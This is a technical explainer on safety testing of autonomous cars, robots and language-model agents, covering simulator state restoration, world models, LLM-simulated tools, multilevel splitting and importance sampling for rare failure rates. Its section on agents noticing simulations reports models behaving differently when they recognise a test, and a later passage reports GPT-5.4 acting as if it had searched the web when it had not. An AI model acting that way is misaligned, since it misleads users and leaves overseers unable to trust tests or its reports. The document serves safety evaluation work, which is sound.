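Like early aborts in a robot test, these rules can hide the failure a safety tester is looking for, such as an agent deleting the wrong customer's account. A search that never presses the delete button cannot find this failure, and one that delays pressing it may use up its budget first. If the agent deletes an account on a live service, the search can no longer return to its earlier states.

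The tester can instead block the request just before it leaves the browser and count the attempt as a failure. The account survives, so the search can go back and try again. But blocking the request hides what the agent would have done next. It might have noticed its mistake and told the user, or gone on to delete a hundred more accounts. To find out, the tester needs a service that carries out the deletion and can then be restored to its earlier state.

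## Can the search run on a copy that can be restored?

A search can return to earlier states as often as needed if it runs on a copy that the tester controls, such as a simpler driving simulator, a video model of a robot's workspace or a program that imitates a bank. The tester then checks each failure on the real system or a more faithful simulator. Each check starts from the beginning, so the real system never has to return to the middle of a run.

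In the five-stage driving example, suppose the accurate simulator can only restart, but a copy that takes less compute can restore states. The search needs 50,000 steps on the copy for each crash it finds. If only one in ten of these crashes also happens in the accurate simulator, the tester needs ten searches on average, or 500,000 steps on the copy. Checking the ten crashes takes 500 steps each, so the accurate simulator runs for only 5,000 steps. Searching in the accurate simulator by replay would take 150,000 steps, even if every replay were perfect. Using the copy works only if it can produce the crash.

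### From a simulation to a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues checked simulated failures with a real car. They built a detailed simulation of a test track in California. In the simulation, a car running the open-source driving software Apollo turns right while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. They varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating, and how long the hesitation lasted. In about 2% of 1,294 simulated runs, the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian, which counted as unsafe.

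They then ran seven of these cases on the track with a pedestrian dummy:

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5, including a collision |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Setting up took eight people half a day, and about 25 runs took another half-day. At that pace, all 1,294 cases would have taken 52 half-days. The simulated cases were a random sample, and the simulator never restored a state, so the experiment provides evidence about the checks but not about the search.

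One of the simulated failures was unsafe in two of four track runs and the other in three of four, so one safe run is not enough to dismiss a candidate. Some of the variation probably came from the equipment, because a person had to start the dummy by hand after a countdown.

### Adapting a crash to a better simulator

A crash found in a simple simulator may not happen in a more accurate one, perhaps because the car brakes slightly earlier, but the tester can still use it as a starting point. *Approximate methods for validating autonomous systems in simulation* (Koren, 2021) describes using low-fidelity runs, which take less computation, to reduce the number of high-fidelity runs needed to find failures.

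The method relies on the backward algorithm, the technique behind Go-Explore's training phase. The algorithm starts training near the end of a recorded run and gradually moves the starting point back to the beginning. Salimans and Chen (2018) developed it in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* to train a policy from one recorded game. Before each attempt, they fed the policy the recorded steps just before the starting state so that its memory matched the situation. They moved the starting point back whenever at least 20% of attempts scored as well as the recording did from that point.

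Starting near the end helps because the policy has to learn only a little at a time. Suppose a task consists of N choices between two actions, and any mistake ends the attempt. Random exploration needs on the order of 2^N steps to succeed once. The backward algorithm learns the last choice first, then the one before it, and needs on the order of N² steps. For 20 choices, that is about 400 steps instead of about a million, ignoring constant factors.

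In a stress test, the policy chooses the disturbances. The demonstration is a crash from the low-fidelity simulator, and the training takes place in the high-fidelity one. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian at step 100 in the low-fidelity simulator but just misses them in the high-fidelity one. Starting from step 95, the policy may learn to cause a crash by making the pedestrian slightly slower. It then learns to cause one from step 90, and so on back to the start, which produces a complete run that ends in a crash in the high-fidelity simulator.

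Koren's approach has had some success in case studies of driving that represent different mismatches between simulators, such as a difference in time step length. It found failures with significantly fewer high-fidelity steps than adaptive stress testing run in the high-fidelity simulator from the start. A proof of concept on NVIDIA's DriveSim showed that adaptive stress testing can also work with a high-fidelity simulator used in industry.

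The total saving depends on how much computation the low-fidelity steps take. If one high-fidelity step takes as much computation as 100 low-fidelity steps, a million-step search in the low-fidelity simulator takes as much as 10,000 steps in the high-fidelity one. The adaptation is then worthwhile only if it saves more than 10,000 high-fidelity steps.

### The better simulator also has to go back

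The backward algorithm starts most of its training partway through a run, so the high-fidelity simulator needs a way to reach that point. According to AST Toolbox's *ast_toolbox.envs package*, the algorithm needs the same "deterministic resets of the simulator" as Go-Explore, and the software loads saved states for both. AST Toolbox's *ast_toolbox.algos.backward_algorithm module* expects a demonstration that includes the simulator's state at every step. Basic adaptive stress testing in AST Toolbox needs only an initial reset.

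This method reduces the number of high-fidelity steps, but a tester using the standard software must still be able to restore the high-fidelity simulator. A state saved in the simple simulator is usually not enough, because the high-fidelity one may also track tyre forces or sensor delays. The tester can instead run the recorded disturbances once in the high-fidelity simulator and save its state at each step.

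If the simulator is deterministic but cannot load states, the tester could replay the demonstration up to each starting point. This again roughly doubles the number of steps if the starting points are spread evenly along the demonstration. If the simulator varies between runs, replay may miss the starting point. Salimans and Chen note that methods that imitate a demonstration generally need less control over the simulator, because they start every episode from the beginning. A tester could train a policy to imitate the low-fidelity disturbances and then adjust them, but would lose the advantage of starting close to the crash.

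### Learned world models

A learned world model is a neural network that predicts what a machine's cameras will show after each action. A tester can return it to an earlier state by saving and reloading the recent images and anything else the model keeps in memory, so nobody has to put objects back on a real table. The model can also start from an edited image, which makes it easy to create dangerous scenes but also impossible ones.

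*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) adapts Google's Veo 2 video model to a two-armed robot. The model receives images from four cameras and the robot's next movements, and generates the images that follow. The robot's controller responds to these images as it would to real ones.

The researchers compared the model's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight controllers. The model ranked the controllers accurately on familiar tasks but underestimated their success rates, so a search using it would flag some failures that would not happen in reality. For example, if a controller succeeds in 90 of 100 real scenes but the model predicts 70 successes, at least 20 of the 30 predicted failures are false.

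They also used the model to look for unsafe behaviour by adding hazards to images of ordinary scenes. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it shut the lid on a pair of scissors. Both behaviours recurred when the researchers recreated the scenes with real props. These examples show that the approach can work on a physical robot, but they don't show what share of the predicted failures are real.

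Each run in the video model started from its first images and lasted only eight seconds, so the study did not test returning to the middle of a run. The model also had trouble simulating contact between objects, particularly small ones, and in one run an object appeared that had not been in the scene.

More recent models can track average performance very closely. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 between results in its world model and results on real robots. But a high correlation does not mean that individual failures are real. If a model halved every controller's success rate, the correlation would be 1, yet half of the real successes would appear as failures. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that predicted success rates do not always match real ones but are useful for ranking controllers.

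Rankings can also fail outside familiar situations. According to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a model tuned on familiar controllers may misjudge one that reaches new states or exploits an error in the model. A failure search does both, because it looks for unusual states and keeps whatever appears to cause a failure, including model errors such as a glass vanishing from the gripper.

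An archive can make this worse. World models generate each new image partly from their own earlier ones, so an error can carry forward. If the search saves a flawed image and explores from it, everything it finds from there builds on the error. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) found in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* that their model reproduced a robot arm's movements well but had trouble simulating realistic object interaction. A tester looking for dropped or broken objects should therefore keep routes short and start them from real images where possible.

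Some driving systems use a learned model for only part of the simulation. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* describes one example, in which OmniDreams generates the sensor images and a conventional simulator handles traffic and physics. To restore such a system, the tester has to save the state of both parts at the same moment.

### Language models that imitate tools

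Testers of language-model agents can replace an outside service, such as a bank or an email inbox, with another language model that writes the service's replies. The simulated service consists of text and stored data, so testers can copy and restore it along with the agent's checkpoint. Emails the agent sends during a test don't reach real customers.

Models that simulate an environment are weak at keeping track of what has changed. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 400 tool calls in 167 simulated environments. Each model received the current data, the call and the tool's program code, and had to predict both the reply and the resulting data. The models got the data right at least 97% of the time when a call changed nothing, but 10–23% of the time when it changed something. Accuracy was 36–72% for calls that made one change, and no model exceeded 4% for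 calls that made five.

Many of these errors would be hard for an agent to notice. Four of the models still gave the correct reply in 50–64% of cases where a call made at least three changes and the predicted data was wrong. For example, a simulated bank might confirm a payment without reducing the balance. If the agent later checks the balance and pays again, the tester may record a double payment that the simulator caused.

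The benchmark is strict. One wrong detail makes the whole prediction wrong, and some details, such as the time a program ran, cannot be known without running it. The main tests also used the models without extended reasoning. Even so, a tester who can write ordinary code to store balances and messages should do so, and use a language model only where the exact wording matters less.

*MCP-Persona* (2026) takes the code-based approach and checks it against real tools. For 50 recorded interactions with the workplace app Lark, half of them unsuccessful, the researchers reconstructed the data that existed before each call and loaded it into the simulator. The simulated and real tools therefore started from the same state, so any difference came from how the tools worked. Code based on observations of the real tools reproduced the server's specific error messages much better than code written from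 documentation alone, which tended to return generic ones.

A language model can also simulate more convincingly when it has more information. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool replies and read-only access to network services. Another model then saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It wrongly chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, which is close to chance.

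This shows only that the simulation looked realistic to that model, and the simulation's replies may still have been wrong. Read-only access to a live service also prevents full restoration, because the service may return a different answer the next day. A tester can avoid this by saving each answer and returning the same one whenever the search goes back to an earlier state.

### Do agents notice the simulation?

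An agent that recognises a test may behave differently, so a failure could appear only in the simulation or only outside it. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read complete runs and classify whether each was a test. It labelled 98.9–100% of runs from conventional evaluations as tests, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. Many of these classifications seemed to be based on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

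They also simulated deployment by having a model write the next reply in real conversations. On this measure and two others, including how often the model's reasoning mentioned being tested, the rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. Tests that start from real material are evidently much harder for a model to recognise.

A failure search may lose some of that advantage. It plants strange documents and favours unusual events, so the runs that end in failure may look less natural than the conversations they started from. The tester should apply the same detection test to those runs in particular, and check the agent's reasoning for signs that it suspected a test.

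### False candidates and missed failures

A false candidate usually wastes the time spent checking it, which was 10 to 15 minutes per run on Fremont and colleagues' track. A failure that the copy cannot produce may be a much more serious problem, because the search cannot find it and so nobody checks it. The collision on the track happened because Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. A simpler simulator that gave the planning software the pedestrian's exact position could not have produced that crash, however long the search ran.

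Checking candidates does not reveal how many failures the copy misses. Suppose a tester uses one of two copies:

| | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that the search proposes | 10 | 10 |
| Failures that the checks confirm | 8 | 8 |
| Real failures that the copy cannot produce | 2 | 72 |
| Share of real failures found | 80% | 10% |

The checks give the same result for both copies because they cover only cases in which the copy fails. To learn about the other cases, the tester has to run the real system in situations where the copy does not fail.

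Fremont and colleagues did this in 15 runs, one of which was unsafe. In that case the pedestrian was never closer than 5.85 metres in simulation, but came within 1.94 metres on the track. The researchers chose the cases deliberately, and ten of the runs used cases near simulated failures, so one in 15 is not an estimate of how often the simulator is wrong.

Even a low error rate among the cases that were safe in simulation would matter, because they greatly outnumber the unsafe ones. About 26 of the 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe. If 62.5% of those were real failures, as in the track runs, there would be about 16 real failures among them. If 1% of the remaining 1,268 cases were also real failures, the simulator would have missed about 13, or almost half of all the real failures.

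A random sample of supposedly safe cases can detect an error rate of that size. Ruling out a rate above about 1% would require 300 runs without a failure, which would take 12 half-days on the track, not counting the set-up. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would require about 30,000 such runs, or 1,200 half-days. Sampling therefore finds common gaps in the copy but can miss rare failures.

Monitoring after release can provide a much larger sample. Williams and colleagues predicted how often GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. They expected 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and later measured 35.2. They then ran GPT-5.4 in the simulation on its own real conversations and found that most of the error came from differences between the simulated and real environments. A sample of 10,000 conversations would have had a 16% chance of containing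 the behaviour at the predicted rate and a 97% chance at the measured rate.

The tester can also recreate the conditions of a failure or near miss on the real system in the copy and see whether the same thing happens. Fremont and colleagues fed the pedestrian's timing from several track runs back into their simulator. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope correctly. The tester can try to correct a specific difference like this before the next search.

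## What can be said about failure rates without restoring states?

A tester can estimate a failure rate without restoring a state from the middle of a run. Several methods start every run from the beginning and correct for how they chose the disturbances. An archive search such as Go-Explore makes no such correction, so it can find crashes but can't estimate how often they happen.

### Why an archive search gives no rate

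Suppose a search restores one near miss 1,000 times and continues with ordinary random disturbances, and 300 of the continuations end in a crash. This near miss then leads to a crash about 30% of the time. To get a failure rate, the tester also needs to know how often ordinary driving produces the near miss. If it happens once in 1,000 trips, it adds 3 crashes per 10,000 trips, but if it happens once in a billion trips, it adds only 3 per 10 billion. The archive could look the same in both cases, because the search favours rarely visited cells and keeps only the best route to each. Its visit counts result from those rules, so they don't measure how often ordinary driving reaches each cell.

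Plain sampling avoids this problem. The tester runs N ordinary episodes and counts the failures. If the true failure probability is p, the typical relative error is

√((1 − p) / (Np))

as O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, show. For a failure that happens once in a million runs, an error of 10% takes 100 million runs and an error of 1% takes 10 billion. The methods below try to reach the same accuracy with far fewer.

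### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting divides a rare failure into a series of less rare steps. For the car and the pedestrian, the levels could be a closest distance below 5 metres, then 3, 2 and 1, and finally a collision. A run can't reach a level without having passed the ones before it, so the failure probability is a product:

P(failure) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × … × P(failure | last level before it)

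Each factor is much larger than the whole product and takes far fewer runs to estimate. The method works as follows:

1. Start 1,000 ordinary runs from the beginning and record the share that reach level 1.
2. Save the state of each successful run at the moment it first reaches the level.
3. Pick saved states at random, start 1,000 new runs from them with new random disturbances, and record the share that reach the next level.
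4. Repeat this up to the failure, then multiply the shares.

In step 3, the method copies intermediate states, as Go-Explore does. Its result is a probability because, unlike Go-Explore, it picks the saved states at random instead of favouring rare or promising ones, and it records every success and failure.

Suppose there are five levels and one run in ten passes each. The failure probability is 0.1⁵, or 10⁻⁵. With 1,000 runs at each level, the estimate for one level has a squared relative error of 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009. If the levels are independent, these squared errors roughly add, so the relative error of the product is √(5 × 0.009), or about 21%. Plain sampling would need about 2.2 million full runs to reach the same accuracy. Splitting uses 5,000 runs, most of which start partway through.

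The 21% is an ideal figure because it assumes that the runs within a level are independent too. In practice, the next 1,000 runs start from about 100 survivors, and runs that start from the same survivor share its history. Suppose all crashes come from the 1% of level-1 states in which the driving software has lost track of the pedestrian. With 100 survivors, there is a 37% chance that none is in such a state, which makes the estimate zero, and a 26% chance that two or more are, which makes the estimate at least about double the true value. Repeating the whole procedure several times with new random numbers would reveal the problem, because the results would disagree.

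The choice of levels also matters a great deal, according to *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026). The paper describes the scheme above, called Fixed Effort, and an alternative called RESTART, which splits a run when it reaches a higher level and merges the copies when they fall back.

If a simulator can't load states but always responds the same way to the same inputs, testers can make the copies by replay. The example then takes at most 5,000 full runs, far fewer than 2.2 million. A return policy is not a valid substitute because it brings the system to whichever version of the state it can reach most easily, whereas the formula needs a random draw from the versions that ordinary runs reach.

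### A lane change split into stages

*Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2024) applies splitting to a simulated car that must change lanes around an obstacle. All the randomness comes from a statistical model of a real lidar-based detector's errors. The levels come from a score that measures how close a run comes to breaking a formally stated traffic rule.

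Their method sets the levels as it goes. It starts with 250 four-second runs. At each stage it discards the 25 safest and replaces each one with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor. The copy matches the survivor until the survivor first crossed the current level, and the simulator runs it anew from there. Each stage multiplies the estimate by 225/250, or 0.9.

| Traffic rule | Share of 100,000 ordinary runs that broke it | Estimate by splitting (five repetitions) | Estimate from 250 ordinary runs |
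|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 0.91% | 0.88% ± 0.62% | 1.2% |
| Don't brake unnecessarily | 0.20% | 0.15% ± 0.21% | 0 |
| Don't hold up traffic | 0.36% | 0.47% ± 0.34% | 0 |
| Don't drive faster than traffic to the left | 0.0048% | 0.035% ± 0.18% | 0 |

Splitting gave a usable order of magnitude for three of the rules, but its average estimate for the rarest violation was seven times too high. The method was also sensitive to the number of runs it discarded. With poor settings, all the remaining runs sometimes had the same score, and the method could not continue.

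The comparison with 250 ordinary runs favors splitting, which used more simulation. Reaching a probability of 0.2% takes about 59 stages if each multiplies the probability by 0.9, which adds nearly 1,500 partial runs to the first 250. The same total number of full ordinary runs would have had a relative error of about 54% on the braking rule, while the splitting estimates varied by more than their average. Innes and Ramamoorthy leave a comparison at equal computation to future work. Splitting's advantage should grow as failures become rarer, but this experiment doesn't demonstrate it.

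### Importance sampling

Importance sampling needs no copies. The tester makes dangerous disturbances more common than they really are, runs each test from the start, and gives each failure a weight that undoes the change. If p(x) is the ordinary probability of a sequence of disturbances x, and q(x) is its probability under the changed odds, the estimate from N runs is

(1/N) × Σ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), summed over the runs that fail.

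In the five-stage driving example, each stage has a 1 in 100 chance and the collision happens once in 10¹⁰ runs. Suppose the tester raises the chance of each stage to 1 in 2. About one run in 32 then ends in the collision, and the tester weights each collision by (0.01/0.5)⁵, or 3.2 × 10⁻⁹. A batch of 1,000 runs produces about 31 collisions, which gives the correct estimate of 10⁻¹⁰ with a relative error of about 18%. Plain sampling would need about 320 billion runs to reach the same relative error.

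To raise the odds of the five stages, the tester has to know what they are, and an archive search can find them. Corso and colleagues note that other search methods can in principle supply the failures from which importance sampling learns. The tester can then use the search to find an example of a failure, and estimate its probability with a fresh batch of runs from the start.

That probability covers only the kind of crash that the changed odds produce. Suppose the car can also crash in another way, with an ordinary probability of 10⁻⁹, and the changed odds produce this crash in only one run in a million. A batch of 1,000 runs will almost certainly miss it and give an estimate of 10⁻¹⁰, about an eleventh of the true total. In the one batch in a thousand that contains it, the estimate jumps to about 900 times the true total. The method is unbiased because the estimates average to the true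 total over endless batches, but nearly every batch gives an estimate that is too low.

The usual warning sign, a low effective sample size, may not appear. The effective sample size falls when a few runs carry most of the weight, but in this example all the observed crashes have the same weight, so it is as high as it can be. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that unseen kinds of failure can ruin an estimate while the effective sample size stays high.

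Long runs add another difficulty, because the weight of a run is the product of the weights of its steps. If the changed odds differ from the ordinary ones by 5% in the same direction at each of 200 steps, the weight changes by a factor of about 17,000.

### Learning the odds with the cross-entropy method

When the tester doesn't know which odds to change, the cross-entropy method can learn them:

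1. Draw a batch of runs using the current odds, which at first are the ordinary ones.
2. Keep the most dangerous share of them, commonly between 1% and 20%.
3. Choose the settings θ that maximise Σ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ) × log q_θ(xᵢ) over the runs kept. This makes similar runs more likely, with the weights correcting for the odds that produced them.
4. Repeat until the dangerous runs are failures. Then draw a new batch and apply the importance-sampling formula.

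O'Kelly and colleagues showed in 2018 that this could work with a complete driving system, using a simulated car on a stretch of Californian motorway with five other vehicles. The method adjusted the vehicles' starting positions, angles and speeds, and 404 parameters of the neural network that drove the other five. It learned to box the car in and to speed up the vehicles behind it by about 20%. Depending on how rare the event was, the learned odds produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous situations as ordinary traffic.

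For one of the rarest events measured, 100,000 runs with the learned odds gave an estimate of 19.8 ± 8.9 per million, compared with 20 ± 14 from 100,000 ordinary runs and 12.4 ± 3.1 from 1.3 million. But learning the odds had taken another 500,000 runs, in 100 rounds of 5,000. With 600,000 ordinary runs, the relative error would have been about 37%, slightly better than the 45% from the learned odds. Learning the odds is worthwhile if the event is rarer, or if the tester can use the same odds for several versions of the software.

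Changing the odds of detector errors can produce many crashes and still give a poor estimate of the crash probability. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, tested an automatic braking system in the CARLA simulator. When they made the detector miss half of all obstacles, 77 of 100 runs crashed and the estimated crash probability was 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸. When they used learned odds that depended on the distance to the car in front, 52 of 100 runs crashed and the estimate was 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is 33 orders of magnitude higher. The lower estimate is probably far too low, because its crashes involved detector errors that would hardly ever occur together. The higher one can't be checked against a reference value, because 10,000 ordinary runs produced no crash.

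Such tiny figures also depend heavily on the model of ordinary conditions. The braking model treats missed detections as independent of one another in any given situation. If something the model leaves out, such as glare, makes a real camera miss many images in a row, crashes will be much more common than estimated.

### Odds that depend on the current state

*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) uses a neural network to set the probabilities of different disturbances at each step, based on the current state. For example, the network can push a pendulum further in the direction it is already leaning. Testers need to read the simulator's state but don't need to restore it, because every run starts from the beginning.

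They compared this method with plain sampling and with a cross-entropy method that ignores the state. All three used 50,000 runs per estimate. The table gives the average relative error over ten estimates.

| System | Failure probability | Plain sampling | Cross-entropy | State-dependent odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car at a crosswalk | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 28% | 22% | 9% |
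| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 74% | 113% | 9% |

Each reference probability came from 10 million ordinary runs, so it is uncertain by about 4–7%. The smallest errors in the table are close to that uncertainty.

The pendulum result is a real case of a missed failure. The pendulum can fall to either side, but the cross-entropy method learned to push it only one way, and its estimates of the failure rate were roughly half the true value. The estimates also agreed closely with one another, so repeating the test would not have revealed the error.

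Innes and Ramamoorthy saw a more extreme version of this in their lane-change tests. A cross-entropy method with a neural network estimated the failure rate at less than a thousandth of its true value for the safe-distance rule, and at practically zero for the other three rules. For one rule, the method produced more and more violations as it learned while its estimate kept falling, which suggests that it had settled on a few very unlikely violations.

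### Changing a whole sequence of noise

It is also possible to use the levels of multilevel splitting without copying states. Corso and colleagues describe a version that treats a run as a list of all its random inputs. It keeps the lists that reached the current level, copies them, changes each copy slightly, and runs it from the start. Each new list x′ depends only on the previous one, x, so the lists form what statisticians call a Markov chain. If the new run no longer reaches the level, the method goes back to x. Otherwise it accepts x′ with probability

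min(1, p(x′)/p(x))

provided that a change from x to x′ is as likely as the reverse. In the long run, this rule produces lists in the same proportions as ordinary runs that reach the level, so the tester can multiply the shares as before. Engineers call this subset simulation.

The method copies a list of inputs, which any tester can store. It needs a simulator that responds to the same inputs in the same way. It also needs access to the noise values themselves, not just the random seeds, because it works by making small changes to the noise.

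It is unclear how well the method works on long runs. Corso and colleagues write that it scales better to many dimensions than the cross-entropy method, while Delecki and colleagues write that Markov chain methods are generally feasible only in problems with few dimensions. In the driving example, a small change in the first ten seconds could move the parked van and undo everything that followed, so the method would reject most early changes. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of test methods, reports that engineers in the driving industry say they already use similar techniques but find scenarios with many variables difficult.

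### Newer estimates for language models

Language models suit these methods because every call can start afresh. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used subset simulation to estimate how often a random prompt makes a model write an extremely long response. The method creates each prompt by converting a list of 200 random numbers into about 40 tokens. It starts with 1,000 prompts, keeps the 100 that produced the longest responses, and changes them to create 900 new ones for the next level.

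Claude Sonnet 4.6, at a high reasoning setting, had an estimated probability of 3.35 × 10⁻⁴ of reaching 20,000 tokens, based on 3,700 calls. If all the samples were independent, the relative error would be about 17%, and plain sampling would need roughly 100,000 calls to match that precision. The real error is larger because neighbouring prompts in a chain resemble each other. For GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, the estimated probability was 1.3%.

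These rates do not apply to ordinary use, because a failure rate depends on the distribution of inputs as well as the system, and the prompts here are strings of loosely related tokens. The method builds the prompts from the vocabulary of a small language model, and replacing that model with another changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude.

Yang and colleagues instead estimate the probability of a rare output from a fixed prompt. They retrain a copy of the model to produce the output more often, generate whole responses with it, and weight each one by its probability under the original model. They tested this on small models, with events such as a particular token appearing in the response. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including the retraining. With 128 responses per estimate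 from GPT-2, 95% of the estimates in this range were accurate to within a factor of about 16. The tester needs the model's weights and a training signal that covers every form of the failure. Such a signal is much easier to write for a single token than for an agent that deletes a database.

Failure rates are also harder to estimate for agents. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate how often a model responds harmfully to single questions, and notes that longer conversations would also require modeling the user's replies.

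*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies splitting inside a small model. The method copies and changes the numbers in the model's final layer instead of continuing a run. It would be unbiased in its ideal form, but in practice it relies on a fitted approximation of how those numbers normally vary.

| Method | What it copies | What the tester needs |
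|---|---|---|
| Splitting by continuing runs (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2024) | The state at each level | State restoration or exact replay |
| Importance sampling with the cross-entropy method (O'Kelly and colleagues) | Nothing | An initial reset and control of the disturbances |
| State-dependent odds (Delecki and colleagues) | Nothing | The same, and a readable state |
| Subset simulation (Eshra and colleagues) | Lists of random inputs | An initial reset and control of each random input |
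| Retrained model (Yang and colleagues) | Nothing partway through a response | The model's weights |
| Splitting inside a model (Parulekar and Liu) | Values in the final layer | Access to those values |

### When ordinary runs find no failure

If each run fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester can be 95% confident that p is below the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

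p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

After 3,000 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. To get the bound below 10⁻⁵, the tester needs about 300,000 runs without a failure. Corso and colleagues give a more general bound, based on Hoeffding's inequality, but for the same 3,000 runs it is much looser, at about 2.5%.

The 0.1% figure applies only to the version of the system that the tester ran and to the distribution of situations in the test. The runs also have to be independent. If the tester recorded 100 street scenes and ran each one 30 times, the 3,000 runs contain only 100 independent scenes. The tester can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3% of such scenes reliably lead to a crash.

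When importance sampling finds no failures, testers can't bound the real failure rate as they could after ordinary runs, because sampling with changed odds may miss the failures altogether. In the lane-change tests, the cross-entropy method found no violations of the rule about traffic to the left. Ordinary testing also found none in 250 runs, but that result supports an upper bound of 1.2%, and the true rate of 0.0048% is well below it.

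### When an archive search finds no failure

An archive search that makes 3,000 attempts without a crash does not establish any bound on the failure rate. Suppose a car crashes in 1% of ordinary runs, always at junctions, but the search stays on the motorway because it keeps finding new cells there. It could easily make 3,000 attempts without a crash. A tester who applied the formula for independent runs would then report a failure rate below 0.1%, when the true rate is 1%.

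The tester can make narrower claims from the same search. If 300 independent continuations of one restored state end without a crash, the chance of a crash from that state is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. RARE's evaluation of archived states uses similar statistics. However, the continuations must use ordinary disturbances, not Go-Explore's bursts of repeated random actions. Bounds for individual states also can't be combined into a failure rate unless the tester knows how often ordinary runs reach each state.

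A search that finds no failures can also be evidence of coverage, meaning how much of the range of possible situations it has explored. Corso and colleagues describe measures of how evenly the visited states fill that range. Coverage may never come close to 100% because many conceivable states are unreachable, so some testers instead stop when new samples hardly increase it.

Unreliable returns weaken this evidence too. If the search tries to return to a near miss 300 times but arrives and explores from there only 75 times, the bound on the chance of a crash rises from 1% to 4%. If the search doesn't check whether it arrived, the tester can't calculate a bound. Coverage may also stop growing because the search keeps failing to reach the edge of the explored area, which looks the same as a search with nothing left to find. A test report should therefore count confirmed arrivals in each cell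 instead of attempts, and list the cells that the search found once but could not reach again.
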